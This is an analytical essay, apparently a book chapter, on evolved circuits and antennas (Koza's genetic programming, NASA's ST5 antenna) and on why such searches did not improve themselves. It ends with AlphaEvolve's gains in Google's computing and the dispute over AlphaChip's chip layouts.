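In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs structured as trees. Here each tree gave instructions for building a circuit. Construction began with an embryo, a trivial circuit with an input, an output, a few fixed resistors and one or more wires that the instructions could alter. Some instructions turned a wire into a component, and others changed the layout, for example by duplicating a component or connecting a point to ground. Small branches of arithmetic set each component's value, which could range over ten orders of magnitude.

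In a simplified example, a tree grows a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. The first instruction turns the embryo's wire into an inductor, a coil that passes low frequencies more easily than high ones. The second adds another inductor and a new wire in line with the first. The third connects the new wire to ground through further wires, and the fourth turns one of these into a capacitor, which lets high frequencies escape to ground. An END instruction stops growth on each branch. The result is one rung of a "ladder" filter, and a larger tree can add more rungs. Crossover swaps branches between two trees, so instructions that built a useful part of one circuit can build it in another.

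Koza and colleagues emphasized that they gave the program no electrical theory, but they chose the embryo and the permitted components for each problem. For the filters, they allowed only inductors and capacitors, the components an engineer would use, and they included extra fixed parts in the amplifier's embryo.

### Scoring a filter at 101 frequencies

A modified version of SPICE, a circuit simulator of 217,000 lines of code, predicted how each finished circuit would behave. The low-pass filter had to pass every frequency below 1,000 Hz and suppress every frequency above 2,000 Hz. SPICE calculated its output at 101 frequencies between 1 Hz and 100,000 Hz, and the fitness function added up the errors:

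fitness = Σᵢ W(dᵢ, fᵢ) × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the difference between the actual and ideal output at frequency fᵢ, and W is a weight of 1 for an acceptable error and 10 for an unacceptable one. The ideal output was 1 volt below 1,000 Hz and 0 volts above 2,000 Hz, and the five test frequencies in between did not count. A perfect filter would score zero. At a frequency the filter should pass, an output of 0.98 volts added 0.02 to the total. An output of 0.90 volts was outside the permitted range, so it added 10 × 0.10, or 1.

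This score rewarded even slight success. In one run, the best circuit of the first generation had a single working component, a capacitor connected to ground, which filters a signal slightly. Selection could build on that, whereas a half-finished parity circuit had scored no better than a constant output. Most of the first random circuits were so badly formed that SPICE could not simulate them. They received a penalty score of 100 million, and within a few generations SPICE could simulate most candidates.

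Each generation contained 640,000 candidates, 10,000 on each of 64 processors. Every processor regularly sent some of its better candidates to its four neighbours. Unlike Thompson's tests on a physical chip, this work was easy to divide, because a simulator gives a candidate the same score on every computer.

| Circuit | Generation of the best design | Candidates by then, in millions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
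| Low-pass filter | 32 | 21 | acceptable at every test frequency |
| High-pass filter | 27 | 18 | acceptable at every test frequency |
| Frequency discriminator | 106 | 68 | acceptable at every test frequency |
| Square-root circuit | 60 | 39 | output almost exactly right, with 36 transistors |
| Robot controller | 31 | 20 | total travel time 1.5 per cent above the optimum |
| Amplifier | 109 | 70 | amplified a signal 1,000 times with little distortion |

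All six problems produced a satisfactory circuit on the first or second run. To get a high-pass filter instead of a low-pass one, the researchers only had to change the fitness function, and evolution swapped the positions of the inductors and capacitors, as an engineer would. The robot controller sometimes turned away from a nearby target first, when that was the quickest way to reach it. The frequency discriminator did a similar job to Thompson's circuit, producing half a volt for tones near 256 Hz, one volt near 2,560 Hz and nothing otherwise. But it could use capacitors and inductors, so it did not have to rely on the quirks of a particular chip.

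Koza and colleagues checked the winning circuits with a second, commercial simulator. This guards against errors in the first simulator but not against effects that both leave out.

### Old patents and two new ones

The low-pass filter had the ladder layout that George Campbell patented in 1917. Another run produced the more efficient elliptic filter, which Wilhelm Cauer had patented in the 1930s. A later review, *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010), listed 76 results from Koza's group and others that he considered comparable to human work. They included optical lenses, quantum algorithms, antennas and a transistor arrangement that Sidney Darlington patented in 1953.

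A more demanding test used six analogue circuits patented in 2000 and 2001. Genetic programming matched the function of all six, but only one of its circuits would have infringed the original patent. The others used the same principle in a different structure or solved the problem in a new way. The same thing happened with six patented lens systems. These differences make it unlikely that the researchers accidentally built the known answers into the set-up. They also mean that the evolved circuits equalled the patented ones only on the qualities the fitness function measured. Koza acknowledged that such a function generally omits some of what the original inventor had in mind.

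The runs for these six circuits each took 80 hours on 1,000 processors, equivalent to about nine years on one. A 29-day run produced two improved designs for controllers, which are devices that keep something such as a machine's speed or temperature at a set value. The designs received a US patent in 2005.

### Did more computing make the search better?

Koza argued that genetic programming produced more results, and more substantial ones, as computing power increased. He supported this with results from the five computer systems his group used between 1987 and 2002.

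| System | Years in use | Speed compared with the first | Human-competitive results | Typical achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | results unrelated to patents |
| 64 PowerPC processors | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | 20th-century patented inventions |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | physical layout as well as topology and sizing |
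| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | 21st-century patented inventions |

The 29-day run used almost ten times as much computing as a typical run on the last system. Koza counted it as a further step, which brought the total increase in computing to about 130,000-fold.

The record shows that more computing helped, but the number of results grew far more slowly than the computing. The last system was 68 times faster than the PowerPC machine and produced the same number of results, though in about two years instead of five. The argument therefore depends on the later results being harder to obtain. That is plausible, but a patent's date is only a rough guide to difficulty, and the 1917 filter was an important invention in its time. Even if the ranking is right, each step up took roughly ten times as much computing as the one before.

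The researchers also improved their methods during these years. In 1996, shortly after the PowerPC machine arrived, they introduced the technique of growing circuits from an embryo, so some of the progress that Koza attributes to computing may have come from better programs. Somebody would have to run the old programs on the new machines to separate the two effects.

The extra computing came from outside the search, from chip companies and the people who paid for the machines. Koza linked it to Moore's law, which he took to mean a doubling of computing power about every 18 months. Between 1987, when his group began using its first system, and 2000, when it began using its last, that rate would give an increase of about 400-fold. The group got 13,900-fold because it also bought many more processors. Its evolved filters, amplifiers and controllers did not go into those processors, and they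 did not speed up the simulators, which took most of the computing time for most of the 76 results.

Koza predicted that if computing power kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take 48 minutes in ten years and 48 seconds in twenty. He did not claim that the process would accelerate itself. His prediction was about how quickly the old designs could be found again, not how much harder a design each doubling would make possible.

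### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission used three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kilograms, to test new equipment and study how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each satellite needed two antennas small enough to fit in a cylinder 15 centimetres high and wide. In every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, the signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions (a gain of 0 decibels). The antenna also had to reflect little of the signal back down its cable. Its voltage ratio, which equals 1 when nothing is reflected, could be at most 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency.

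In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) evolved antennas made of bent wire. Their first program built antennas from trees of drawing instructions, much as Koza's trees built circuits. One instruction added a wire of a given length and thickness, others rotated the direction of the next wire, and a fork in the tree made a fork in the antenna. The instructions built a single arm, and the program copied it three times at 90-degree intervals. A second program did not allow forks and stored the position of each bend, so an arm with four segments needed 12 numbers.

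The first program multiplied three penalties together, and lower scores were better:

F = reflection × gain error × weak directions

The team used the reflection penalty to steer the search. At the receiving frequency, the program treated any ratio below 1.1 as 1.1, because there was no point in improving it further. It left ratios between 1.1 and 1.25 unchanged. Above 1.25, it added twice the excess, so a ratio of 1.5 counted as 1.5 + 2 × 0.25, or 2. The other two penalties depended on the gain at intervals of 5 degrees, and increased for each direction in which the gain was too low.

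The team calculated these figures with an established simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code. Simulating an antenna on the full satellite would have taken too long, so they replaced the satellite's body with an infinite flat sheet of metal. They then checked promising designs on a sheet with the size and shape of the satellite's top. To leave room for errors in the simulation, they set the target gain in the fitness function to 0.5 decibels instead of the required 0.

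They also allowed for errors in manufacture. The first program simulated each antenna several times, with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. This is the same idea as Thompson's plan to test every circuit on ten chips, but it needed no extra hardware. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

### The contractor's antenna and the change of orbit

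NASA had separately hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design an antenna by conventional methods. The laboratory's engineers produced a four-wire helix. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix, and did not need the helix's additional circuit for adjusting the signal's timing.

The two teams designed for slightly different targets. The helix did not strictly meet the gain requirement, but mission managers accepted it because it came closer to a second, "desired" pattern, with a stronger signal at wide angles. The evolutionary program did not take that pattern into account. Its best antenna met the gain requirement in NASA's test chamber, but the measured reflection was slightly above the limit. Lohn and colleagues attributed the excess to a mismatch in the test equipment and expected the antenna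 to comply once they corrected the mismatch.

Linden, Hornby and colleagues report a more direct comparison, measured on a model of the satellite. A pair of helices had an efficiency of 38 per cent, a helix paired with an evolved antenna 80 per cent, and a pair of evolved antennas 93 per cent. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) also reports that the best antennas from both original programs outperformed the contractor's.

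While the first evolved antenna was being tested for flight, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work at angles from 0 to 40 degrees off its axis. The existing design could not, because an antenna with four identical arms sends no signal straight along its axis. The program that evolved it always made four copies of one arm, so running it longer would not have removed this blind spot.

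To fix the problem, the engineers changed the program to evolve a single arm. They also ruled out forks, which had been hard to build precisely. Because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, they replaced one of the penalties with one for uneven gain around the axis. Within a month they had designed a new antenna and built a prototype. The new antenna was launched on one of the mission's antenna mounts on 22 March 2006, and Linden and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

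### What the simulators made possible

SPICE and the antenna simulator let researchers test large numbers of candidate designs without building them. This was possible only because engineers had already worked out the relevant physics and written it into software. The simulators' predictions were also accurate. When the NASA team later evolved an antenna element for a communications satellite, laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation.

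The designs were also small. The largest of the six circuits had about 50 components, and the antenna was a few bent wires. A slightly better design nearly always scored slightly higher, and a close approximation was good enough, which is not true of exact digital logic. Koza listed good simulators, a clear objective and tolerance of approximate solutions among the conditions that favour genetic programming. People supplied all of these in both projects, and they also had to revise the search when the antenna's objective changed.

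These successes did not mean that evolution had displaced ordinary design tools. Koza counted a result as human-competitive if it met any one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention, equalling a published scientific result or doing well in a competition against people. None of the criteria required anybody to use the result. A rediscovered filter from 1917 qualifies, even though engineers could already look up the design.

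A commercial component has to satisfy many requirements at once. Haddow and Tyrrell describe a later attempt by Koza's group to match a commercial amplifier, in which the fitness function combined 16 measures, including gain, supply current and stability. The researchers had to improve their search methods and give the program more knowledge of circuit design, both general and specific to the amplifier. To evolve Koza's earlier filters, the program had needed little beyond a list of components and a target curve.

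## Why none of these cases became self-improving

With a few small exceptions, the evolved designs described so far did not improve the searches that produced them. The table compares the five cases on the factors that determine whether a search can speed itself up.

| | Tone discriminator | CAM-Brain modules | Exact logic circuits | Chips that adapted or repaired themselves | Analogue circuits and antenna |
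|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | measurement on a real chip | the machine's own chips | simulation of every input; from 2011, a proof | chip tests, a target output or the user's examples | physics simulators |
| Evaluation cost | 5 seconds per candidate | about 0.0001 seconds per candidate, plus 30 minutes of human thought per module | 4 times as much for each extra bit in a multiplier | about 0.001 seconds for a small transistor circuit | one simulation or more per candidate |
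| Scaling of search | not measured; 250,000 tests for 1,800 bits | human work rose in step with the number of modules | over 170 times as many candidates for 5 bits as for 4 | kept low by limiting what could change | about 10 times the computing for each step in Koza's ranking |
| Portability | poor, even within one chip | should be complete, as the networks were digital | complete | clocks tuned chip by chip; repairs tied to one temperature | good where the simulator was accurate |
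| Who set the goal | the researcher | a person, for every module | the designer's specification | engineers, or the hand's user | engineers |
| Did the product enter the next search? | only as a starting point for the same task | no | only as the reference for the next check | once, as part of a larger circuit | no |
| What ended or limited it | discontinued chip; dependence on one chip | bankruptcy | growth in tests and candidates; rival design tools | small circuits; fault detection that could itself fail | need for a good simulator and a complete list of requirements |

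The three technical limits vary a great deal from case to case: the resources needed for evaluation, the scaling of search, and portability. The antenna, for example, largely avoided the portability problem that spoiled the tone discriminator. The entries in the row on the next search are nearly the same for every case.

### When a loop speeds up

The time a search takes to find its next improvement is:

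T = N × c / s

Here N is the number of candidates tried, c is the work needed to score one, and s is the speed of the search machinery. If a search tries a million candidates, scoring each takes 1,000 computing steps, and the machine performs 10 million steps a second, the search takes 100 seconds.

The easiest improvements usually come first, so N × c tends to rise from one improvement to the next. Let d be the factor by which it would rise if nothing about the search changed. Let g be the factor by which the latest improvement shortens the search, whether by lowering N, lowering c or raising s. Then:

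next time / last time = d / g

The loop accelerates only while g is greater than d. If g is 1, the product has no effect on the search, and each improvement takes d times as long as the one before.

Multipliers give the clearest figure for d. Based on Vasicek's numbers, d is at least 680 for the step from four bits to five. Suppose that a 4-bit multiplier takes one minute to evolve and that the difficulty keeps rising at this rate, which is a guess beyond five bits. Suppose too that engineers build each new multiplier into the computer that runs the search, and that each one makes the computer 25 per cent faster.

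| Multiplier | Time if the search never improves | Time if each multiplier speeds it up by 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 5-bit | 11 hours | 9 hours |
| 6-bit | 321 days | 206 days |
| 7-bit | 598 years | 306 years |

The loop in the last column is closed, but its progress still slows almost to a stop. For it to accelerate, each multiplier would have to make the search more than 680 times faster. Even a 25 per cent speed-up is a generous assumption, because if a processor spends a tenth of its time multiplying, a multiplier that took no time at all would make it only 11 per cent faster.

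### What the products contributed to the next search

In practice g was 1, or close to it. Tone discriminators, filters and antennas do jobs that don't help run an evolutionary algorithm. Multipliers do help, but processors multiply 32- or 64-bit numbers, and gate-by-gate evolution had only reached multipliers for five-bit numbers.

The exceptions were limited. When Thompson moved his final population to another corner of the chip, it recovered in 100 generations instead of the original 5,000. This cut N fiftyfold, but for a task the population had already solved. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reusing a previously evolved converter as part of a larger one saved some work in the second search but did not improve the search in general.

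The method that shrinks logic circuits and checks them by proof came closest to a real loop of self-improvement. Each accepted circuit becomes the parent of the next candidates, and Vasicek notes that it also becomes the reference against which the solver checks them. A smaller reference should usually make a smaller formula, so each success may make the next check a little faster. If checking time fell in proportion to the number of gates, the average reduction of 34 per cent would make checking about 1.5 times faster by the end of a run. But the gains diminish because a circuit has a minimum size and the remaining savings become harder to find.

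People made the changes that cut N or c by a large factor. Thompson replaced a crude score with an integrator. Vasicek and Sekanina borrowed the equivalence checker from chip design. Programmers cut the time for a 5-bit multiplier from four hours on 60 computers to about six seconds on one, a factor of roughly 144,000, ignoring differences between the computers. That is far more than d, so a system that could have changed its own search in this way would have met the condition at least once. Evolved circuits could not make such changes, because the search varied only circuits.

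A fixed goal would have stopped the process anyway, just as Thompson's circuit stopped changing well before his run ended. Timmis and colleagues wanted hardware evolution to continue after finding one good solution, as it does in living things. They also called for algorithms that could work towards imprecise objectives, because nobody can know in advance how well a damaged circuit might still perform. But once a circuit has the top score, selection cannot favour a better one until somebody supplies a harder task.

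### Faster machines would not have been enough

Suppose engineers had found some other way to raise s. If each extra component doubles the work, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle about ten more components in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. In general, if each step multiplies the work by d, a machine S times faster gains log S / log d steps. For multipliers, d is 680, so a thousandfold speed-up gains about 1.06 bits. Koza's last computer system was 13,900 times faster than his first, which would gain about 1.5 bits. If computing power doubles every 18 months, each further bit takes 14 years.

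The gain is even smaller if only part of the machinery gets faster. For example, loading configurations 130 times faster would make Whitley and colleagues' oscillator search only about 4.4 times faster, because counting each candidate's pulses would still take a second.

These figures take the growth in N as given, but one experiment shows that this growth depends heavily on how the genome describes a circuit. Füchslin, Maeke and colleagues (2007), in *Evolving inductive generalization via genetic selfassembly*, evolved multipliers that work for numbers of any length. Each genome described up to ten types of logic block, at 96 bits per type. A block had sockets on its left and top edges and plugs on its right and bottom edges. A program filled a square board with copies of these blocks, placing at each position the type whose sockets best matched the plugs of the neighbours above and to the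 left. The same few types could fill a board of any size.

Once the board was big enough for numbers of about four bits, the number of candidates needed did not depend on its size, so larger multipliers required no extra search. Füchslin and colleagues tested candidates during evolution on numbers of up to eight bits and found that four bits were usually enough, yet the resulting designs could multiply 32-bit numbers correctly. *Semantically-Oriented Mutation Operator in Cartesian Genetic Programming for Evolutionary Circuit Design* gave 5 bits as the record for multipliers in 2020, so that is a record for Cartesian genetic programming, not for evolution in general.

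They also reduced c, scoring candidates on as few as 16 multiplication problems instead of the 65,536 in an exhaustive test of an 8-bit multiplier. Sampling worked here because the genome was too short to store separate answers for many cases, so circuits made lasting progress only by capturing a general rule, for example, that multiplying by a power of two shifts the digits.

The test problems evolved too. Each genome carried its own set, and when two individuals competed, each circuit had to solve the problems in its opponent's genome, so the problems became harder as the circuits improved. The search was therefore improving part of its own evaluator, but it ended when multiplication was solved. To evolve an arithmetic logic unit, which adds two numbers or compares their bits on command, the researchers had to start another search with different settings, which allowed more logic in each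 block and let the edges of the board evolve. The evolved multiplier did not help with this. It would also have been a poor choice for a faster processor, because its board has 16n² positions for n-bit numbers, while a textbook array multiplier needs about n² cells.

Vasicek doubts that long genomes are the main obstacle, at least when shrinking an existing circuit, since direct descriptions of circuits with thousands of gates worked well for that. The two results are compatible, because a search that starts from a working circuit only has to avoid breaking it, not find the pattern from nothing.

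### Lost chips, lost money and lost researchers

Other explanations do not involve technical limits. Whitley and colleagues point to the loss of the XC6200 and to FPGA manufacturers' later practice of keeping their configuration formats secret for cost and security reasons. They think later writers blamed scaling and slow evaluation in retrospect. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* also describes direct evolution as complicated and error-prone because the formats were undocumented.

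This explains the end of Thompson's line of work better than it explains anything else. Researchers evolved multipliers in simulation, which did not require an XC6200, and the multipliers still stayed small. Other reconfigurable hardware existed, including the transistor arrays from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Heidelberg, and the Cell Matrix. Haddow and Tyrrell describe the Cell Matrix as an array in which each cell receives its configuration from its neighbours and no faulty configuration can damage the chip. Whitley and colleagues reasonably reply that none of these devices was as easy to obtain as an FPGA.

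The return of an open FPGA provides a partial test, and the old difficulties recurred. Most random circuits on the new chip scored zero, often because nothing was connected to the output pin, so Whitley and colleagues first had to try a few dozen to find one that scored anything. In their simplest experiment, which rewarded large swings in the output voltage, the score rose slowly for long periods and then jumped. A useful group of blocks could sit idle until a single change connected it to the output. An oscillator they evolved failed on other chips of the same model. A few years of work on cheap hardware cannot show what twenty uninterrupted years might have achieved, but the technical limits clearly did not come from the XC6200.

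The CAM-Brain Machine project ended for lack of money. Starlab went bankrupt before anyone had tried to join thousands of modules, so it is unknown whether technical limits would have stopped the project anyway. Lack of money does not explain the other four cases. NASA launched its evolved antenna five years after Starlab's bankruptcy, and the European Community paid for the POEtic chip.

Neural networks may have drawn talented people away from evolvable hardware, but the dates make this unlikely to be the main cause. Timmis and colleagues described the scaling problem in 2005, and Haddow and Tyrrell published their pessimistic review in 2011, before the deep learning boom began around 2012. The largest advances in evolved logic came between 2011 and 2015, as the boom was getting under way. The boom could still have kept newcomers out of the field later. Counting the researchers who left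 would not settle whether neural networks drew them away, because researchers also leave fields that have disappointed them.

### Competition from ordinary design tools

Evolution also had a strong competitor in industry's usual method of designing digital chips, which Timmis and colleagues explained to their own field in 2005. An engineer describes the circuit in a specialized programming language. A program called a synthesizer turns the description into a circuit, using a library of components and respecting limits on timing and power. For an FPGA, another program assigns the logic to blocks, chooses the wiring and produces the configuration bits. Engineers simulate the description before synthesis and the circuit after it, analyse the timing once the layout is complete, and then test the programmed chip in the product. If a check fails, they revise the description and run the tools again.

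Evolvable hardware had to offer "substantial, significant advantages over an established method". Timmis and colleagues wrote that a "big" evolved system had a few hundred transistors, about the level of the microprocessor industry in the 1970s, while chips at the time had around 100 million. Conventional tools could handle chips that large partly because engineers describe a chip as a hierarchy of parts. Vasicek thinks it makes no sense to optimize a whole processor gate by gate, and expects that evolution would also need to divide large circuits into pieces.

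These tools had the feedback that evolved circuits lacked. They ran on computers whose chips earlier tools had helped to design, so better chips made the next round of design faster. Engineers still wrote the descriptions and improved the tools, and the manufacturing process improved as well. Evolutionary algorithms gained from the same progress, as Koza's computers show, but contributed almost nothing to it.

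Competition explains why companies did not adopt evolved circuits, but it cannot explain why the circuits were small. A researcher could have evolved a 16-bit multiplier gate by gate even if nobody wanted to buy it. Similarly, an engineer can draw the 30-input parity circuit in minutes, and evolution failed to find it only because of the score. Haddow and Tyrrell thought the choice of problem was a mistake, and they excluded n-bit multipliers from their definition of evolvable hardware because traditional methods can already produce them.

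The circuits that Vasicek optimized after 2011, however, had thousands of gates and were a third smaller than the output of a standard academic tool, yet the industry remained sceptical. Neither circuit size nor the computation needed for evaluation was still the main obstacle, so competition and the industry's other requirements better explain the outcome of that later work.

The successes with antennas and analogue circuits fit both accounts. Engineers had weaker automatic tools for these jobs, so evolution had less competition. The scores of such designs also tend to change gradually as the design is altered, and Vasicek reports a belief that evolution suits analogue circuits better for this reason. Because the two advantages occur together, we cannot tell from these cases which mattered more.

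### Circuits that nobody could understand

Haddow and Tyrrell write that engineers usually cannot formally verify evolved systems and often find it hard to work out how they function. Thompson's circuit is the extreme example, since its logic diagram does not determine what it does. It could not have passed through the industry's design process, in which every check compares a circuit with a description.

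An obscure circuit is also hard to build on. Füchslin and colleagues say that circuits evolved from examples tend to be "idiosyncratic and irregular", which makes them difficult to use as modules or to extend to larger problems. This would have held back a self-improving process even without sceptical customers, because one evolved circuit could not easily become a component of the next. Their own multipliers were regular enough that people could analyse the pattern and confirm it would work at any size.

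But engineers did not always need to understand a design to use it. NASA flew an antenna whose shape no engineer would have drawn. Its engineers could measure the antenna's signal in a test chamber, so they did not need to know why the wires bent as they did. The hardware industry still had objections to optimized logic circuits, even though a solver can prove such a circuit correct however strange it looks.

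## AI systems that improve the chips and programs they run on

Evolved circuits almost never helped with the next search. Some current AI systems, however, help improve the programs and chips they run on. Most of them rely on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text using an enormous collection of writing and code. The model can write new text or code when given written instructions, called a prompt.

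### Language models as the source of variation

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm makes random changes, and nearly all of them do harm, as they did to Vasicek's circuits. Software is just as fragile, since changing a random character usually stops a program from running.

*Evolution through large models* (2022), an OpenAI paper, proposed giving this job to a language model. Such models learn partly from records of how programmers revise their code, so they can suggest changes that a person might make. In the main experiment, a model helped evolve hundreds of thousands of working programs that built walking robots in simulation, a task that was not in its training data.

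Suppose a program sorts a long list slowly. A random edit might delete a bracket, while a language model might swap in a faster sorting method from a textbook. The model's suggestion can still be wrong, so the search still needs an evaluator. Producing the suggestion also takes far more computing than flipping a bit, but a search that wastes fewer attempts can use more computing on each one.

### How AlphaEvolve works

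Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) compares the system with FunSearch, the laboratory's earlier one. FunSearch used millions of suggestions from small language models to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of suggestions and can evolve hundreds of lines. Because it needs fewer suggestions, AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate, whereas FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

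The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few others as examples. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement. The model returns the passages of code to change and their replacements. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements, runs the evaluation function, and stores promising results in the database for later rounds.

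Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt includes one version that labels 79.6 per cent of images correctly and the current version, which labels 86.2 per cent correctly. The model generates a proposal to add layers to the network and change the training method, with reasons for both. The evaluator then trains the modified classifier to test the changes.

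The evaluator can save computing by running easy tests first and dropping candidates that fail them. The original system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for large numbers of quick suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. When the researchers removed parts of the system, results got worse both with only a small model and with the same starting program given to the model every time, so the language model and the evolution both contributed.

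Unlike the earlier searches, which varied only circuits, AlphaEvolve varies programs, including programs that search. For many mathematical problems, it evolved search programs rather than solutions. Each new program received the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at fine adjustments. The language model could also suggest improvements to the instructions in its own prompts. These instructions evolved in a separate database, and results were worse without this feature.

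A search program evolved by AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of this type, derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needs 49. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

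### Savings in Google's own computing

Much of the work of training a language model is matrix multiplication, but Google's savings came from more routine changes to its software. Google also targeted its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for improvement.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | How it tested candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rule for assigning jobs to machines | simulation of Google's data centres | recovered 0.7 per cent of total computing capacity |
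| rule for dividing up large matrices | running time on real TPUs | program 23 per cent faster; Gemini's training time 1 per cent shorter |
| low-level code for running a language model | running time, with checks on random inputs | core part 32 per cent faster, surrounding code 15 per cent |
| arithmetic circuit in a TPU | area, power and checks of correctness | removed unnecessary bits |

The first rule is short enough to write out. When a job arrives, Google's scheduler scores every machine that has room for it and picks the highest:

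score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. A machine on which the job would take half of each scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1), or −3. A machine on which it would take 80 per cent of the processor capacity and 20 per cent of the memory scores −5.25. The scheduler ranks the second machine lower because it would soon run out of processor capacity with most of its memory unused. The rule only ranks machines that can run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it.

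The second change had the most direct effect on Google's AI. The program that multiplies large matrices on a TPU first divides them into blocks that fit in the chip's memory, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the block size using half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and the researchers tested the rule on the other half. The two reported gains imply that this program accounted for only about 5 per cent of Gemini's training time, so even eliminating that time entirely would shorten training by only about 5 per cent.

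The TPU circuit is weaker evidence. AlphaEvolve simplified it early in the design process, and TPU engineers confirmed the new version was correct. But the ordinary design software that runs later had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve's improvements do feed into its later searches, because it uses Gemini and runs in Google's data centres. If the first two gains applied in full to Gemini's training, Google could do about 1.7 per cent more training in the same time. The cycle would speed up only if the next gain were less than 1.7 per cent harder to find. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and estimate that a full cycle, in which the gains help to produce a better AlphaEvolve, takes months.

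Switching to AlphaEvolve produced a much larger speed-up. Finding the rule for matrix blocks took days of automated experiments, whereas engineers had previously spent months on such work. This is a one-time gain from replacing one method with another. To repeat it, the next version of AlphaEvolve would have to do the same work in hours.

The comparison also leaves out the work of defining the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and rewards guided it to valid solutions. De Garis had allowed half an hour for each module of the artificial brain. The effort is easier to justify at Google, where a single evaluator can help improve code that runs in every data centre for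 years.

### AlphaEvolve after its first year

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In the review, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into those chips. The review does not specify how large the gain was or whether this was the circuit from 2025. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

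Some outside users had larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Substrate, a semiconductor company, made its simulations of lithography (the process that prints circuits onto silicon) several times faster. Google's training code improved by only 1 per cent, probably because specialists had already worked on it far more than on Klarna's. Google chose which successes to publicize and did not report how many attempts failed.

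The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a free system that can use language models anyone can download. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

Google had used AI in laying out its chips for several years before AlphaEvolve. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, the researchers claimed that their system could match or beat human layouts in under six hours, while a team of Google's chip designers took several weeks to produce layouts by hand. Google has used the system for its TPUs, so these layouts, too, become part of the hardware that trains later AI systems.

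AlphaChip uses neither a language model nor evolution. It is a neural network that learns by trial and error which placements earn a good score, an approach called reinforcement learning. It places the macros on a grid one at a time, and another program then arranges the small logic cells around them. With the weights from later tests, the score is:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

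AlphaChip's network is scored on quick estimates of how much wire the chip will need, how tightly its parts are packed and how crowded its wiring will be. The network receives this score only after it has placed every macro. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for needing a great many trials as a result.

In 2022 another group at Google claimed that simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip. This much older method makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the public version of Google's code. Anna Goldie and other members of the AlphaChip team replied that the tests had used too little computing power and outdated chip technologies, and might have stopped training too soon. They also said the tests had left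 out pre-training, in which the network is first trained on other chips.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) set out to answer these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. The latest version uses the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, up to twice the recommended amount of training, and designs for a more modern technology. Its results for BlackParrot, a four-core open-source processor, show what the two sides disagree about.

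| Method | Cost score (lower is better) | Wire length | Total lateness of signals | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 metres | 1,487 nanoseconds | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 metres | 3,013 nanoseconds | 896 |
| Commercial design tool | 1.024 | 23.1 metres | 356 nanoseconds | 3 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 metres | 322 nanoseconds | under 12 hours of a person's time |

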